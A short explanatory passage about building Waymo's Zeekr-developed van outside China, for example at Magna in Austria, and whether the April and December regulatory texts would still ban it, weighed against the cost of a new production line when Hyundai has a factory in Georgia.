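Building the van outside China would be the most complicated alternative. Magna built the Jaguar I-Pace in Austria and could in principle build the van, which was developed in Gothenburg. That might satisfy the April text if Zeekr were no longer the van's maker or supplier. The December text would probably still ban the van, because it reportedly covers vehicles designed by a foreign entity of concern. Waymo would also have to pay for a new production line to make a few thousand vans a year, when Hyundai already has a factory in Georgia.
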